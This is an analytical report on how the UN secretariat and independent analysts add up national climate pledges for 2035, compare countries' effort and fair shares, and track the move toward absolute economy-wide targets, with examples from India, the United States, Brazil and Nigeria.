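UNFCCC's *Technical document* describes the secretariat's method for 2025. If a government states the emissions it expects in the target year, the secretariat uses that figure. Otherwise it calculates one using a method that depends on the type of pledge. For an intensity target, it multiplies the promised ratio of emissions to GDP by a range of official and independent GDP projections. It leaves out policy-only pledges and co-benefits unless the government has estimated the resulting emissions. Of the 64 Parties that had filed new pledges by the end of September 2025, 57 had a 2035 target that the secretariat could use.

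The secretariat then applies growth rates from published scenarios to the gases and sectors that a pledge leaves out. Analysts can reasonably differ over which scenario to use. Climate Resource, which makes similar estimates, used one called SSP5 until 2023, when it switched to a newer one that assumes current policies continue. International flights and shipping belong to no country's inventory, so the secretariat adds their emissions separately. It assumes that CO2 from flights stays level between 2025 and 2035, and that shipping emissions in 2030 will be 20 to 30 per cent below their 2008 level.

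As in 2024, the secretariat converts every pledge, gas by gas, using the IPCC's newest warming potentials. It used an older set in the synthesis of the first pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Annex*, which counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of CO2 instead of about 28. The world emits very roughly 370 million tonnes of methane a year, so that change alone adds about 1.1 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent to the total. The secretariat therefore recalculates old pledges with current data before comparing them with new ones. It also scales its world totals to match the best estimates of past emissions, a step called harmonisation.

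For forests, the secretariat follows each government's own accounting rules as far as the data allow. For instance, if a Party won't count wildfire emissions in the target year, the secretariat also excludes them from the base year. If nobody has projected how much a country's land will absorb, the secretariat may hold the latest figure constant. It also assumes that countries never count a traded emission cut twice.

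Finally, it adds up the pledges twice, with and without their conditional parts, and normally uses the average as its headline figure. The invented example below shows how this produces a range.

| Part of the total in 2035 | Low (million tonnes) | High (million tonnes) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, absolute target | 60 | 60 | None |
| Country B, intensity target | 150 | 180 | GDP growth |
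| Country C, baseline target | 70 | 90 | The lower figure depends on foreign support |
| Country D, no target for 2035 | 40 | 50 | Analysts' assumptions |
| Flights and shipping | 10 | 10 | None |
| Total | 330 | 390 | |

If these sources emitted 400 million tonnes in 2019, an analyst would report a cut of 10 per cent, with a range of 2.5 to 17.5 per cent. The range isn't a statistical margin of error, because its ends assume that all the uncertain items turn out low together or high together, which is unlikely. Actual emissions could still fall outside the range, because it also assumes that each government does exactly what it promised.

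### Four UN figures in a year

The secretariat published four different figures for 2035 between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | New pledges counted | What the figure covers | Emissions in 2035 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 64 Parties, about 30% of world emissions | Those Parties only, without land use | 17% lower (11 to 24%) |
| 28 October 2025 | The same, plus announced targets | The world | About 10% lower |
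| 10 November 2025 | 113 Parties, 69% of world emissions | The world, with land use | 12% lower (7 to 18%) |
| 27 October 2026 | 154 Parties, 71% of world emissions | The world | 6% lower, or 9% with conditional parts |

The first two appeared on the same day and are easy to confuse. *World enters 'new era' of climate action* (Lennon, 2025), a report for the UN's news service, gives both. According to the UNFCCC synthesis, the 64 Parties would emit 13.0 billion tonnes in 2035, which implies about 15.7 billion in 2019. Their cut of 2.7 billion tonnes is 17 per cent of their own emissions but only about 5 per cent of the world's.

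The other 5 points of the 10 per cent therefore had to come from the rest of the world. Hindustan Times' *UN says updated NDCs show progression* (2025) explains that China and the European Union had announced their 2035 targets but not yet filed them, and that the secretariat made additional calculations that included such targets. UNEP also counted announced targets. Its 2025 report had the same cut-off date as the secretariat's, but The Source's *The climate action emissions evidence* says that it covered 63 per cent of world emissions, about twice the secretariat's share, with only 60 Parties.

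Two weeks later, UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), a three-page update, added 49 Parties, including China, the EU and its members. For the enlarged group, the cut without land use was 12 per cent instead of 17. The average fell because the added Parties would together cut their emissions by only about 8 per cent, as the new total of 32.1 billion tonnes implies, so the lower figure doesn't mean that governments had weakened their pledges.

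The update's estimate for the whole world was also 12 per cent, by coincidence, and it relies heavily on forests. Without land use, the world cut is 7 per cent. The two percentages and their tonnages imply that land use released about 2.5 billion tonnes in 2019 and would absorb 0.5 billion in 2035. That change accounts for 3 billion of the 6.7 billion tonnes in the projected fall in world emissions. The increase from 10 to 12 per cent is small compared with the published range and is little evidence of a change in ambition, since the earlier figure already included the largest announced targets.

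### The United States leaves the total

The drop from 12 to 6 per cent is larger, and most of it probably comes from the American withdrawal. In December 2024, the Biden administration filed a pledge to cut net emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035. The secretariat still counted the pledge in 2025, although experts told Hindustan Times that the country was unlikely to keep it. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

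The effect on the world total depends on what replaces the American pledge. The United States emitted about 6.6 billion tonnes net in 2005, so the pledge allowed about 2.4 billion in 2035. For countries outside the Agreement, the secretariat's 2025 method is to use their original pledge, if they made one, or to hold their latest emissions constant. The original American pledge, a cut of 26 to 28 per cent by 2025, allows about 4.8 billion tonnes, while constant emissions would be about 5.5 billion. Replacing the pledge therefore raises the world total by 2.4 to 3.1 billion tonnes, or 4 to 6 per cent of 2019 emissions.

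India's new pledge probably raised the total too. In 2025 the secretariat had no Indian target for 2035. For countries without one, it assumed either that emissions would stay constant after their last target or that they would move gradually towards the long-term target. India's 2035 target allows 1.5 billion tonnes more than its 2030 target, by Climate Action Tracker's conversion. If the secretariat had assumed constant emissions for India, using the actual target would add that amount to the total, almost 3 per cent of world emissions.

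Together, these two changes are larger than the drop from 12 to 6 per cent, which is about 3.4 billion tonnes. Either other pledges partly offset them or the secretariat calculated a lower limit for India. In either case, the total got worse mainly because one large country left and another's actual pledge replaced an optimistic assumption. There is no sign that governments in general had become less ambitious.

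This estimate has two weak points. The 12 per cent is an average of the totals with and without conditional parts, whereas the 6 per cent appears to leave those parts out. The midpoint between 6 and 9 per cent would be a fairer comparison and reduce the drop to 4.5 percentage points. The estimate also assumes that the 6 per cent includes land use, like the 60 per cent cut that The Straits Times compares it with. If it doesn't, the matching figure from 2025 is 7 per cent, and the total has hardly changed.

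The withdrawal also distorts the coverage figures. At the end of 2025, UNDP counted 128 Parties, still including the United States, with about 78 per cent of world emissions. Ten months later the secretariat counted 26 more Parties, including India, but the full group produced only 71 per cent of emissions. The two bodies may use different emissions data, but losing the United States, with about an eighth of world emissions, is enough to explain the fall.

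### UNEP and independent estimates

The percentages in UN reports make their estimates look further apart than they are because the baseline years differ. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP expects the pledges to cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, about twice the secretariat's figure from the same month. UNEP measures the cut from 2025, when it puts emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, while the secretariat measures from 2019.

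*The new NDCs for 2035* (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026), published by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives an independent estimate. All three estimates are close in tonnes. The secretariat's row uses a 2019 total of about 55.6 billion tonnes, as implied by its November 2025 update.

| Estimate | As published | Emissions in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, October 2026 | 6% below 2019, or 9% with conditional parts | 52.3, or 50.6 |
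| UNEP, October 2026 | 11 to 15% below 2025 | 49.6 to 52.0 |
| Hooijschuur and colleagues, June 2026 | 8 to 9% below 2019, or 10 to 12% with conditional parts | 51 to 51.5, or about 50 |

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods treat weak targets differently. PBL expects China, India and Russia to stay well below their pledged limits under existing policies. Hooijschuur and colleagues therefore replace such limits with the lower expected emissions. If they used every target as pledged, their total without the conditional parts of pledges would be 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes higher, or about 57 to 58 billion. World emissions would then be 2 to 4 per cent above their 2019 level, and higher than under current policies alone.

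The secretariat's 2025 method makes no allowance for countries that do better than their targets. Yet its 2026 total is about 5 billion tonnes below PBL's face-value figure. The secretariat must be reading some of the large pledges more strictly, or expecting much more from forests, or both. PBL calls its figures for China's unstated peak and India's GDP-linked limit highly uncertain.

Both treatments of weak targets are defensible, but they suit different purposes. Replacing the targets with projections of current policies gives a better forecast, since India is unlikely to burn extra coal just to reach its limit. But it credits the pledges with cuts that no government has promised. Policies can also be reversed, and projections of their effects are uncertain. An analyst who wants to know what governments have committed to should use the face-value total. It would help if the UN published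 both totals.

Temperature estimates depend even more on which promises analysts include. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which also replaces weak targets, projects 2.6 °C of warming in 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Adding binding long-term targets lowers the projection to 2.1 °C, and adding every announced net-zero promise lowers it to 1.9 °C. In October 2026, UNEP also estimated 2.6 °C for the current pledges. Six days later the secretariat gave a range of 1.7 to 2.3 °C, according to Business Standard, because it counted the long-term targets too.

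UNEP's warming estimates have changed for reasons other than ambition. In 2025 its estimate fell from 2.5–2.8 °C to 2.3–2.5 °C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) warned that updated methods accounted for part of the drop and that the American withdrawal would cancel about 0.1 °C of it. When the estimate rose again in 2026, the report's co-author Anne Olhoff attributed the rise to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, as Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports.

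### Where the range comes from

In *Understanding the origin of Paris Agreement emission uncertainties* (2017), Joeri Rogelj and colleagues calculated total world emissions under many possible readings of the first pledges. They concluded that simple technical clarifications, especially of how countries count energy, would remove part of the spread in these totals. Much of the rest came from legitimate political choices about the form of a pledge.

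The secretariat doesn't divide its range by cause, but its published totals allow a rough division. UNFCCC (2021) estimated world emissions in 2030, and the November 2025 update estimated the 2035 emissions of 113 Parties. Both give results with and without the conditional parts of pledges. All figures are in billion tonnes and exclude land use.

| | World in 2030 (2021 estimate) | 113 Parties in 2035 (2025 estimate) |
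|---|---|---|
| Without conditional parts | 56.5 (54.6 to 58.4) | 32.7 (32.0 to 33.4) |
| With conditional parts | 53.6 (51.7 to 55.5) | 31.4 (30.6 to 32.3) |
| Difference between the two averages | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Width of the whole range | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Conditions therefore account for a little under half of the width in both cases. Some of the rest comes from governments that pledged a range instead of a single number. China's pledge of 7 to 10 per cent spans about 0.4 billion tonnes, and the EU's pledge of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent spans about 0.3 billion. Together, these two ranges could account for around half of the remaining width for the 113 Parties.

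The 2025 global range is 6.2 billion tonnes wide. If the secretariat simply added up the extremes, 3.4 billion tonnes of that width comes from outside the 113 Parties' pledges, mostly from countries that had not yet filed and from flights and shipping. These sources account for more than half of the uncertainty but only about 35 per cent of expected emissions. Late filing is therefore a major reason the UN's estimates were so wide in the year the pledges were due.

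The range may understate the uncertainty from forests. The secretariat calls land-use accounting "a major area of uncertainty", but its world range is 6.2 billion tonnes wide whether or not it includes land use. It seems to have added the same figure, a net absorption of 0.5 billion tonnes, at both ends. The range also leaves out PBL's figure of 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes for weak targets, which is about as large as the range is wide.

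### Conditional parts

The conditions attached to pledges can determine whether the estimated total rises or falls. The IEA, which covers only CO2 from energy and leaves out the American pledge, finds that the new pledges imply a rise of 0.4 per cent a year from 2024 to 2035. If countries also met the conditional parts of their pledges, emissions would fall by about 0.3 per cent a year. Over the eleven years, emissions would rise by about 4 per cent in the first case and fall by about 3 per cent in the second.

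Besides the foreign money that analysts often emphasize, Hooijschuur and colleagues list other conditions that countries attach to their pledges, including ambitious action by other countries and the ability of national parliaments to pass the necessary laws. A donor can provide money, but passing those laws is up to the country itself. Combining all conditional pledges into one total therefore makes it hard to tell how much extra finance would reduce emissions. In 2025 the secretariat averaged the totals with and without the conditional parts, which in effect assumes that countries will deliver half of the conditional cuts, a share that no evidence supports.

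### What more disclosure could and couldn't fix

The secretariat lists the information it still lacks from some pledges: the warming potentials used, emissions by gas, the forecasts behind baseline targets, the rules for forests, how conditions apply in the target year, and plans for carbon trading. The Katowice form already covers most of these items. The new pledges are clearer than earlier ones, with fewer intensity targets and fewer unquantified baselines. The secretariat doesn't say how much each remaining gap adds to the range.

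The most useful single addition to a pledge would probably be the level of emissions the government expects in the target year, in tonnes, with land use shown separately. The secretariat uses a stated level wherever it finds one, so this figure would replace assumptions about GDP, baselines and base-year data. Those assumptions can shift India's limit alone by more than a billion tonnes. Land use contributes 3 billion tonnes to the 2025 estimate, and separate figures for it would show how much of that comes from governments and how much from the secretariat's adjustments. Stating which warming potentials a pledge uses matters less, since analysts can usually convert between sets if they have data for each gas.

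An expected emissions level would mainly settle disagreements between analysts. India's pledge would still allow more emissions if the economy grew faster than the government expected. Only a ceiling in tonnes would remove that risk, but adding one would change the pledge.

Better information about conditions would have a similarly limited effect. If a government said how many tonnes of its pledged cuts depend on finance and how much money it needs, donors could see what their money would buy, but the government still couldn't say whether the money would come. It also couldn't say whether its successors would keep the pledge. The United States had filed a target with a base year and a percentage that anyone could convert into tonnes, and the estimated world total still rose by billions of tonnes when the country left the Paris Agreement.

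## Comparing how much effort unlike pledges represent

Adding up the pledges in tonnes shows whether they are enough, but not which governments should do more, because equal cuts can take very different amounts of effort. Suppose two countries each pledge to emit 10 million tonnes less than they otherwise would. The richer one has a GDP of $1,000 billion and can replace old coal plants at $10 per tonne avoided, so its pledge costs $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of GDP. The poorer one has a GDP of $50 billion and already gets its electricity from hydropower, so it would have to rebuild its steelworks at $150 per tonne avoided. Its pledge costs $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of GDP.

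### Seven measures

Analysts mostly use the measures below. A is the number of tonnes a country avoids, and C(A) is the lowest cost of avoiding them.

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from a past year | 1 − (target emissions ÷ base-year emissions) | An economic collapse looks like effort |
| Cut from projected emissions | 1 − (target emissions ÷ forecast without new policy) | Nobody can check the forecast |
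| Emissions per person | Target emissions ÷ population | Depends heavily on a country's industries |
| Emissions intensity | Target emissions ÷ GDP | Often falls in growing economies without climate policy |
| Marginal abatement cost | C′(A), the cost of the last tonne avoided | Ignores how many tonnes the country avoids |
| Total cost | C(A) ÷ GDP | Needs an economic model |
| Carbon price equivalent | The carbon price that would cut emissions as much as the country's policies do | Needs an economic model |

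Marginal cost and total cost can differ widely. If a country avoids 10 million tonnes of emissions at $20 each and another 10 million at $100 each, its marginal cost is $100 per tonne and its total cost is $1.2 billion.

The carbon price equivalent is useful for governments that rely on regulations, fuel taxes or subsidy reform. The International Monetary Fund's *A framework for comparing climate mitigation policies across countries* (2022) sets out to compare such mixed packages. If efficiency standards cut emissions by 10 million tonnes, and a carbon tax of $30 per tonne would have done the same, the standards have a carbon price equivalent of $30. The figure stays at $30 even if the standards actually cost $60 per tonne. For a pledge rather than a set of policies, the carbon price equivalent is the same as the marginal cost of meeting the target.

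Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto (2016), in *Comparing emissions mitigation efforts across countries*, propose that a good measure should be comprehensive (it captures a country's whole effort), measurable (different analysts get the same value) and universal (it is available for many countries). None of their measures meets all three criteria. Anyone can calculate an emissions cut from a past year, but it reflects much besides policy. Avoided emissions and total cost come closest to what economists mean by effort, but they depend on disputed assumptions, and few models cover small economies. Aldy and his colleagues leave out emissions per person because they regard it as a basis for dividing the burden rather than a measure of effort. They recommend using several measures side by side.

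### The pledges of 2015

They then applied their measures to four pledges, using DNE21+, a model of the world's energy system built by RITE, a Japanese research institute.

| Measure | United States | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 1990 | −15% | −40% | +354% | −28% |
| Change from 2005 | −27% | −35% | +117% | +14% |
| Change from the 2030 forecast | −36% | −42% | About 0 | −6% |
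| Yearly change in intensity, 2015 to 2030 | −3.5% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −5.8% |
| Marginal cost per tonne | $64 | $166 | $0 | $3 |
| Total cost, share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | About 0 | About 0 |

Russia ranks first on emissions intensity and second on the change in emissions from 1990, but its pledge costs almost nothing. China's emissions intensity falls faster than that of the United States or the EU, also at no cost.

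The forecasts behind such figures can be badly wrong. The model projected that China would emit 17.4 billion tonnes in 2030 with or without its pledge, but China's emissions have since levelled off at around 14 billion.

*Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement* (Aldy, Pizer and colleagues, 2016) tested how much the results depend on the model. It applied DNE21+ and three other models (GCAM, MERGE and WITCH) to the pledges of seven economies, though WITCH covered only the United States, the EU, China and India. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest model result, mostly averaged over 2025 to 2030.

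| Economy | Cut from forecast | Marginal cost per tonne | Total cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 to 41% | $40 to $109 | 0.28 to 0.84% |
| EU | 25 to 33% | $45 to $177 | 0.31 to 0.59% |
| Japan | 17 to 20% | $43 to $283 | 0.13 to 0.47% |
| China | 4 to 20% | $1 to $33 | −0.20 to 1.60% |
| India | 0 to 12% | $0 to $19 | 0 to 0.59% |
| South Africa | 4 to 26% | $2 to $39 | 0.01 to 2.11% |
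| Russia | 1 to 9% | $0 to $4 | −0.47 to 0.23% |

(A negative cost means that the country gains overall, for instance because the oil it imports gets cheaper when other countries burn less.)

In every model, the last tonne of emissions cut costs the three rich economies more than it costs the other four. Aldy and colleagues estimate that marginal cost rises by about 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income per person. For total cost, the figure is 0.42 per cent and not statistically significant. So rich countries were clearly accepting more expensive cuts, but it is much less clear that they were giving up a larger share of their income.

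A high marginal cost can also mean that a country is paying more than it needs to. Three of the models found that a single world carbon price of $7 to $28 would have delivered the same total cut. Much of the rich economies' high marginal cost therefore comes from making cuts at home when cheaper ones were available abroad.

RITE funded both studies, and its model puts Japan's marginal cost at $283, compared with $91 and $43 in the other two models. This is a reason to trust mainly the results on which the models agree, though it doesn't show bias, since the models differ in many ways.

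### Japan, the EU and South Africa in 2035

RITE has since applied similar measures to the 2035 pledges governments had filed by the end of 2025. The figures come from Akimoto (2026), in *Analyses on Japanese Emissions Reduction Scenarios and Policy Trends*, and use the midpoint where a government pledged a range.

| Measure | Japan | EU | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per person (tonnes) | 4.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
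| Emissions per dollar of GDP (kilograms) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Marginal cost per tonne | $268 | $158 | $68 |
| Total cost, share of GDP | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

By marginal cost, Japan makes the greatest effort and South Africa the least. By total cost, the order is exactly reversed.

Much of the reversal comes from differences in carbon intensity. South Africa emits more than five times as much per dollar of GDP as Japan, so even cheap cuts add up to a large share of its income. But this probably doesn't explain all of the 4.1 per cent. Even if every avoided tonne cost the full $68, South Africa would have to avoid 0.6 kilograms per dollar of GDP to reach that figure, which is more than it would still be emitting. In the 2016 study, South Africa's total cost in DNE21+ was also unusually high, mainly because other countries' pledges reduced demand for its coal. If the same is true here,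 part of South Africa's "effort" is damage to its exports from other countries' climate policies.

Even when the measures are combined into one score, the ranking depends largely on which ones are included. RITE (2015) gives the best country on each measure a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Applying that scale to these three economies and averaging the two cost measures gives Japan and South Africa 0.50 each and the EU 0.33. The EU comes last because it is in the middle on both. Adding emissions per person, with the lowest counted as best, moves the EU to first place with 0.55, ahead of Japan with 0.47 and South Africa with 0.33.

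The same institute's estimates can also change a great deal over time. In 2021 RITE estimated the EU's marginal cost for its 2030 target at $412. Its new estimate for the stricter 2035 target is only $158, so changes in the assumptions must have outweighed the change in the pledge.

Russia's result looks like a mistake. Akimoto gives it a total cost of 25.7 per cent of GDP, although the Dutch analysts at PBL expect Russia's emissions under existing policies to be lower than its pledge allows. The likely cause is that Akimoto's table lists the pledge as a cut *of* 65 to 67 per cent, when Russia pledged a reduction *to* 65 to 67 per cent of its 1990 emissions, which is a cut of about a third.

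### From effort to fair shares

None of these measures shows how much effort a country ought to make. IGSD (2023), a memo on climate law, notes that international environmental law has no single accepted definition of a "fair share". Researchers have instead turned different principles of fairness into formulas for dividing the emissions that a temperature goal allows.

Hooijschuur and colleagues compared 14 pledges by G20 members with three such formulas. Under "ability to pay", countries with a higher income per person cut more. Under "per capita convergence", each country starts from its current emissions and all move towards the same level per person. "Equal cumulative per capita" also counts past emissions, so countries that emitted a lot in the past are allowed to emit less now.

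| Principle | Pledges consistent with 1.5 °C | Pledges consistent with staying below 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | None | 5 of 14 |
| Per capita convergence | EU, United Kingdom | 9 of 14 |
| Equal cumulative per capita | China, India, Türkiye | 8 of 14 |

No country passes for 1.5 °C under more than one principle. The EU does well if the calculation starts from today's emissions, while China, India and Türkiye do well if it includes past emissions.

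Analysts who apply the same principle can still get a wide range of results. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Hof and colleagues, 2025) lists further choices they have to make, such as which population and GDP projections to use and how far to discount old emissions. The equal cumulative ranges are especially wide because the result depends on the year from which past emissions are counted.

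Climate Action Tracker tries to avoid choosing a single fairness principle by using all of them. Its *Fair share* describes a database of the more than 40 studies that the IPCC used in its Fifth Assessment Report, and newer ones, sorted into seven categories such as responsibility, capability and equality. For each country, Climate Action Tracker weights the categories equally, however many studies each contains. It then drops the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the weighted results and takes the rest as the country's fair-share range.

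To turn these ranges into a rating, the tracker puts every country at the same relative position in its own range and works out how much warming would follow. An invented example with two countries shows the principle:

- Country A's range is 20 to 60 million tonnes, and Country B's is 60 to 160 million.
- The temperature goal allows 115 million tonnes in total.
- The lower ends add up to 80 million, and the ranges are 140 million wide in total, so both countries can be a quarter of the way up: (115 − 80) ÷ 140 = 0.25.
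- A's limit is then 30 million tonnes, and B's is 85 million.

If A pledges 50 million tonnes, it can cite studies to defend this as fair, because 50 is within its range. The tracker would still rate the pledge as too weak, because the world would miss the goal if B made an equally lenient pledge.

Climate Action Tracker estimates that India's pledge allows emissions of 6.3 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with a fair-share level of 3.5 billion for 1.5 °C. Its second benchmark, 2.2 billion tonnes, comes from models that make cuts wherever in the world they are cheapest. It thinks India should make the further cuts from 3.5 to 2.2 billion only with foreign support. The choice of benchmark also affects the rating. For 2030, Climate Action Tracker rates India's intensity target "Insufficient" against its fair share, but its capacity target "Highly insufficient" against the modelled pathway.

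### Criticism from developing countries

Indian commentators usually begin with historical emissions. Down To Earth's *India unveils new UN climate target* points out that India has about 18 per cent of the world's people but has caused only 3.5 per cent of historical emissions. On this view, a rating that requires India to keep its emissions from rising makes it bear the burden of a problem that others caused.

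In 2018 Sivan Kartha and colleagues, including researchers from India, China and South Africa, criticised fair-share studies for "cascading biases against poorer countries". They objected, among other things, to formulas that start from current emissions, such as per capita convergence, because these treat a high emitter's present share as something it is entitled to. Tejal Kanitkar and two Indian colleagues later examined the least-cost scenarios in the IPCC's collection and found that they assume large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor regions until at least 2050. A benchmark based on such scenarios can look achievable for India partly because they assume Indians will stay relatively poor.

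Climate Action Tracker can reply that its fair-share range includes historical responsibility and that it asks India to meet the least-cost benchmark only with outside finance. In *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, the legal scholar Ritz (2022) judges the tracker's equity tool the best available approach. But giving seven categories equal weight makes capability, which appears in at least three of them, count for more than a principle that appears in only one.

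Other assessments use a single equity framework and reach more favourable results. *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, from CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries, concludes that most Parties are doing their fair share for 1.5 °C, counting each Party equally regardless of its emissions.

Another reply is that a pledge can be fair without requiring effort. India's pledge passes the equal cumulative test even for 1.5 °C, but its existing policies already go further than the pledge. The historical argument is a good reason not to expect India to match the EU's cuts. It doesn't show that the pledge requires any effort from India, so a government that wants credit for effort needs different evidence.

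### What governments write about their own pledges

The Paris rules avoid these disputes by having each Party explain why it considers its own pledge fair and ambitious.

India justifies its 2035 pledge by appealing to equity, development needs and the treaty principle that countries have different responsibilities and capabilities. According to Climate Action Tracker, India cites an estimate that developing countries together need $5.0 to $6.9 trillion by 2030, but gives no figure for its own needs. Carbon Brief's *What does India’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action* reports that, on ambition, the pledge emphasises "decoupling economic growth from emissions".

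Japan describes its targets as consistent with 1.5 °C and on a straight path to net zero in 2050. The second claim is easy to confirm, because a straight line from a 46 per cent cut in 2030 to 100 per cent in 2050 passes through 59.5 per cent in 2035, and Japan pledged 60. But Hooijschuur and colleagues note that such a line shows nothing about a country's contribution to the global goal, because the line and its end point may both be too weak. Japan's pledge matches none of their allocations for 1.5 °C.

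Countries were already making such claims in 2015, when Switzerland and the United States said their first pledges were consistent with limiting warming to 2 °C. Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto suggested studying the division of global emissions that those claims implied.

Each of these arguments may be sincere, but together they justify too small a cut in emissions. All of the 14 G20 pledges except Russia's match at least one principle or least-cost pathway for staying below 2 °C. Yet all countries' pledges together would cut world emissions by only 8 to 9 per cent by 2035, while the median pathway to that goal requires a 33 per cent cut. A principle that lets one country cut less usually requires another to cut more, so the pledges can add up to the required cut only if every country uses the same principle.

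Governments are very unlikely to agree on a single principle. They could more easily require each Party to name the principle it relies on, give the numbers it used and state what the other large emitters would have to do under the same formula. Published tools already do most of this arithmetic, so a small government would have only a modest amount of extra work. A Party could still choose the principle that suited it best, but other governments would see at once how much that choice left for them to do.

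## Moving countries towards absolute economy-wide targets

Analysts would have far less converting to do if every government made the same type of pledge. The Paris Agreement favours targets that cover the whole economy, and calls for rich countries to make theirs absolute. But it only encourages other countries to move in that direction, and it sets no deadline.

### Article 4.4 and the 2023 stocktake

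Under Article 4.4, developed countries "should" keep leading with economy-wide absolute targets. The final draft in Paris had "shall", which the American delegation rejected on the last day because a binding duty to cut emissions might have needed Senate approval. The article also encourages developing countries to move "over time" towards economy-wide targets for reducing or limiting emissions, in light of their national circumstances.

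The part of Article 4.4 about developing countries doesn't mention absolute targets. "Economy-wide" describes only what a target covers, so a limit in tonnes for power stations alone would be absolute but not economy-wide. A target that limits emissions may also still let them rise. India's intensity target covers the whole economy, so India can argue that it already has the kind of target Article 4.4 encourages.

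At the end of the first global stocktake, in December 2023, the Parties went a little further and encouraged one another to put "ambitious, economy-wide emission reduction targets" in their 2025 pledges, covering all gases and sectors and aligned with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. This call applied to every country and no longer mentioned targets that only limit emissions. But it too left out the word "absolute", and as the UNFCCC notes, the Parties reaffirmed Article 4.4 and each country's right to determine its own pledge. A government that wants to keep its old type of target can therefore cite the same decision to justify it.

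For most countries, covering all gases was the more demanding part of the call. In its 2023 synthesis, the UNFCCC found that 89 per cent of Parties covered nitrous oxide, but only 36 per cent covered sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment. Even fewer covered nitrogen trifluoride, and at most about a quarter covered all seven gases. The missing gases are a small part of most countries' emissions, and some countries may emit almost none of them.

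### How far pledges have moved

Countries seem to be moving towards absolute targets, but slowly. When the secretariat first added up the pledges, in 2015 and 2016, about half had baseline targets. By 2024, 46 per cent of Parties had baseline or intensity targets and 37 per cent had absolute targets. The 2023 synthesis also reports that a growing number of Parties are moving to absolute targets, but gives no figure.

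Figures for economy-wide coverage are easier to find, though they come from different groups of countries.

| Source and date | Parties covered | Share with an economy-wide target |
|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, September 2023 | 195, latest pledges | 80% |
| UNFCCC, September 2024 | 195, latest pledges | About 80% |
| UNFCCC, September 2025 | 64, new pledges only | 89%, up from 81% in the same Parties' previous pledges |
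| UNDP, December 2025 | 128, new pledges only | Over 75%, counting only targets for 2035 |

The sharp rise in 2025 and the later fall in the last column are very unlikely to reflect real changes in coverage. UNDP counted twice as many Parties as the secretariat and applied a narrower test.

The only fair comparison is between the old and new pledges of the same 64 Parties. The share with economy-wide targets rose from 81 to 89 per cent, or from about 52 Parties to 57. These Parties started from almost the same share as the world as a whole, which is weak evidence that they are typical. But they filed early, and countries that file late may be less willing to widen their targets.

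The share can also change without any country changing its pledge. The EU's joint pledge, which counts as 28 Parties, came too late for the secretariat's 2025 report. Adding it would have raised the share from 89 to 92 per cent.

Not all economy-wide targets are absolute. If about 80 per cent of Parties had economy-wide targets in 2024 and 37 per cent had absolute ones, at least 43 per cent had an economy-wide target of some other type. Converting more than half of the economy-wide targets into tonnes therefore still required a forecast of emissions or GDP, or some other assumption.

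### Brazil and Nigeria

Brazil switched to an absolute target early. Before the Paris Agreement, it had pledged to cut its 2020 emissions relative to a forecast. That pledge allowed about 2,070 million tonnes, far more than one research group expected Brazil to emit under existing policies. In 2015 Brazil promised to cut emissions to 37 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, which meant about 1,320 million tonnes on the inventory of the time. This was at least 150 million tonnes below the same group's projection for 2020, so the new limit required a real cut.

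Brazil could have achieved the same result by lowering its forecast or raising its percentage, so the change of target type doesn't explain the whole difference. South Korea's limit for 2030 stayed at 536 million tonnes when it switched target type in 2020.

Nigeria switched more recently. The IEA calls the country a notable example among the few developing economies whose pledges match their long-term goals. Nigeria now promises to cut its emissions to 32.2 per cent below their 2018 level by 2035. Its 2021 pledge set a target for 2030, measured against a forecast of 453 million tonnes for that year, and put 2018 emissions at about 347 million tonnes. If the new pledge uses the same 2018 figure, the limits compare as follows.

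| Pledge | Calculation | Limit (million tonnes) | Compared with 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pledge for 2030, without foreign support | 453 × (1 − 0.20) | 362 | 4% higher |
| 2021 pledge for 2030, with foreign support | 453 × (1 − 0.47) | 240 | 31% lower |
| New pledge for 2035 | 347 × (1 − 0.322) | 235 | 32% lower |

Nigeria's new limit is almost the same as its old conditional one, but applies five years later. Whether Nigeria has promised more therefore depends on how much of the new cut it will make without foreign support. If it would make the whole cut on its own, the limit is more than a third lower than the old unconditional one, but if most of the cut depends on foreign money, the limit has hardly changed from the old conditional one.

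Nigeria's pledge has become easier to check because it is now measured against emissions in 2018 instead of a forecast. In 2015 Nigeria forecast emissions of about 900 million tonnes for 2030, and six years later it halved that forecast. Its promise to stay 20 per cent below the forecast therefore meant 720 million tonnes at first and 362 million later. Nigeria may also revise its estimate for 2018, as Brazil did for 2005, but such revisions seldom halve a country's total.

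### Why governments switch

Better statistics make it possible to switch to an absolute target, because a government needs a usable emissions inventory for the base year before it can promise a cut from that year's level. Many governments have been improving their inventories. In the 2023 synthesis, 84 per cent of the Parties with new or updated pledges had revised the basis of their targets, such as the reference point or the forecast. But India and Türkiye have inventories too and haven't switched, so good data can't fully explain why other countries have.

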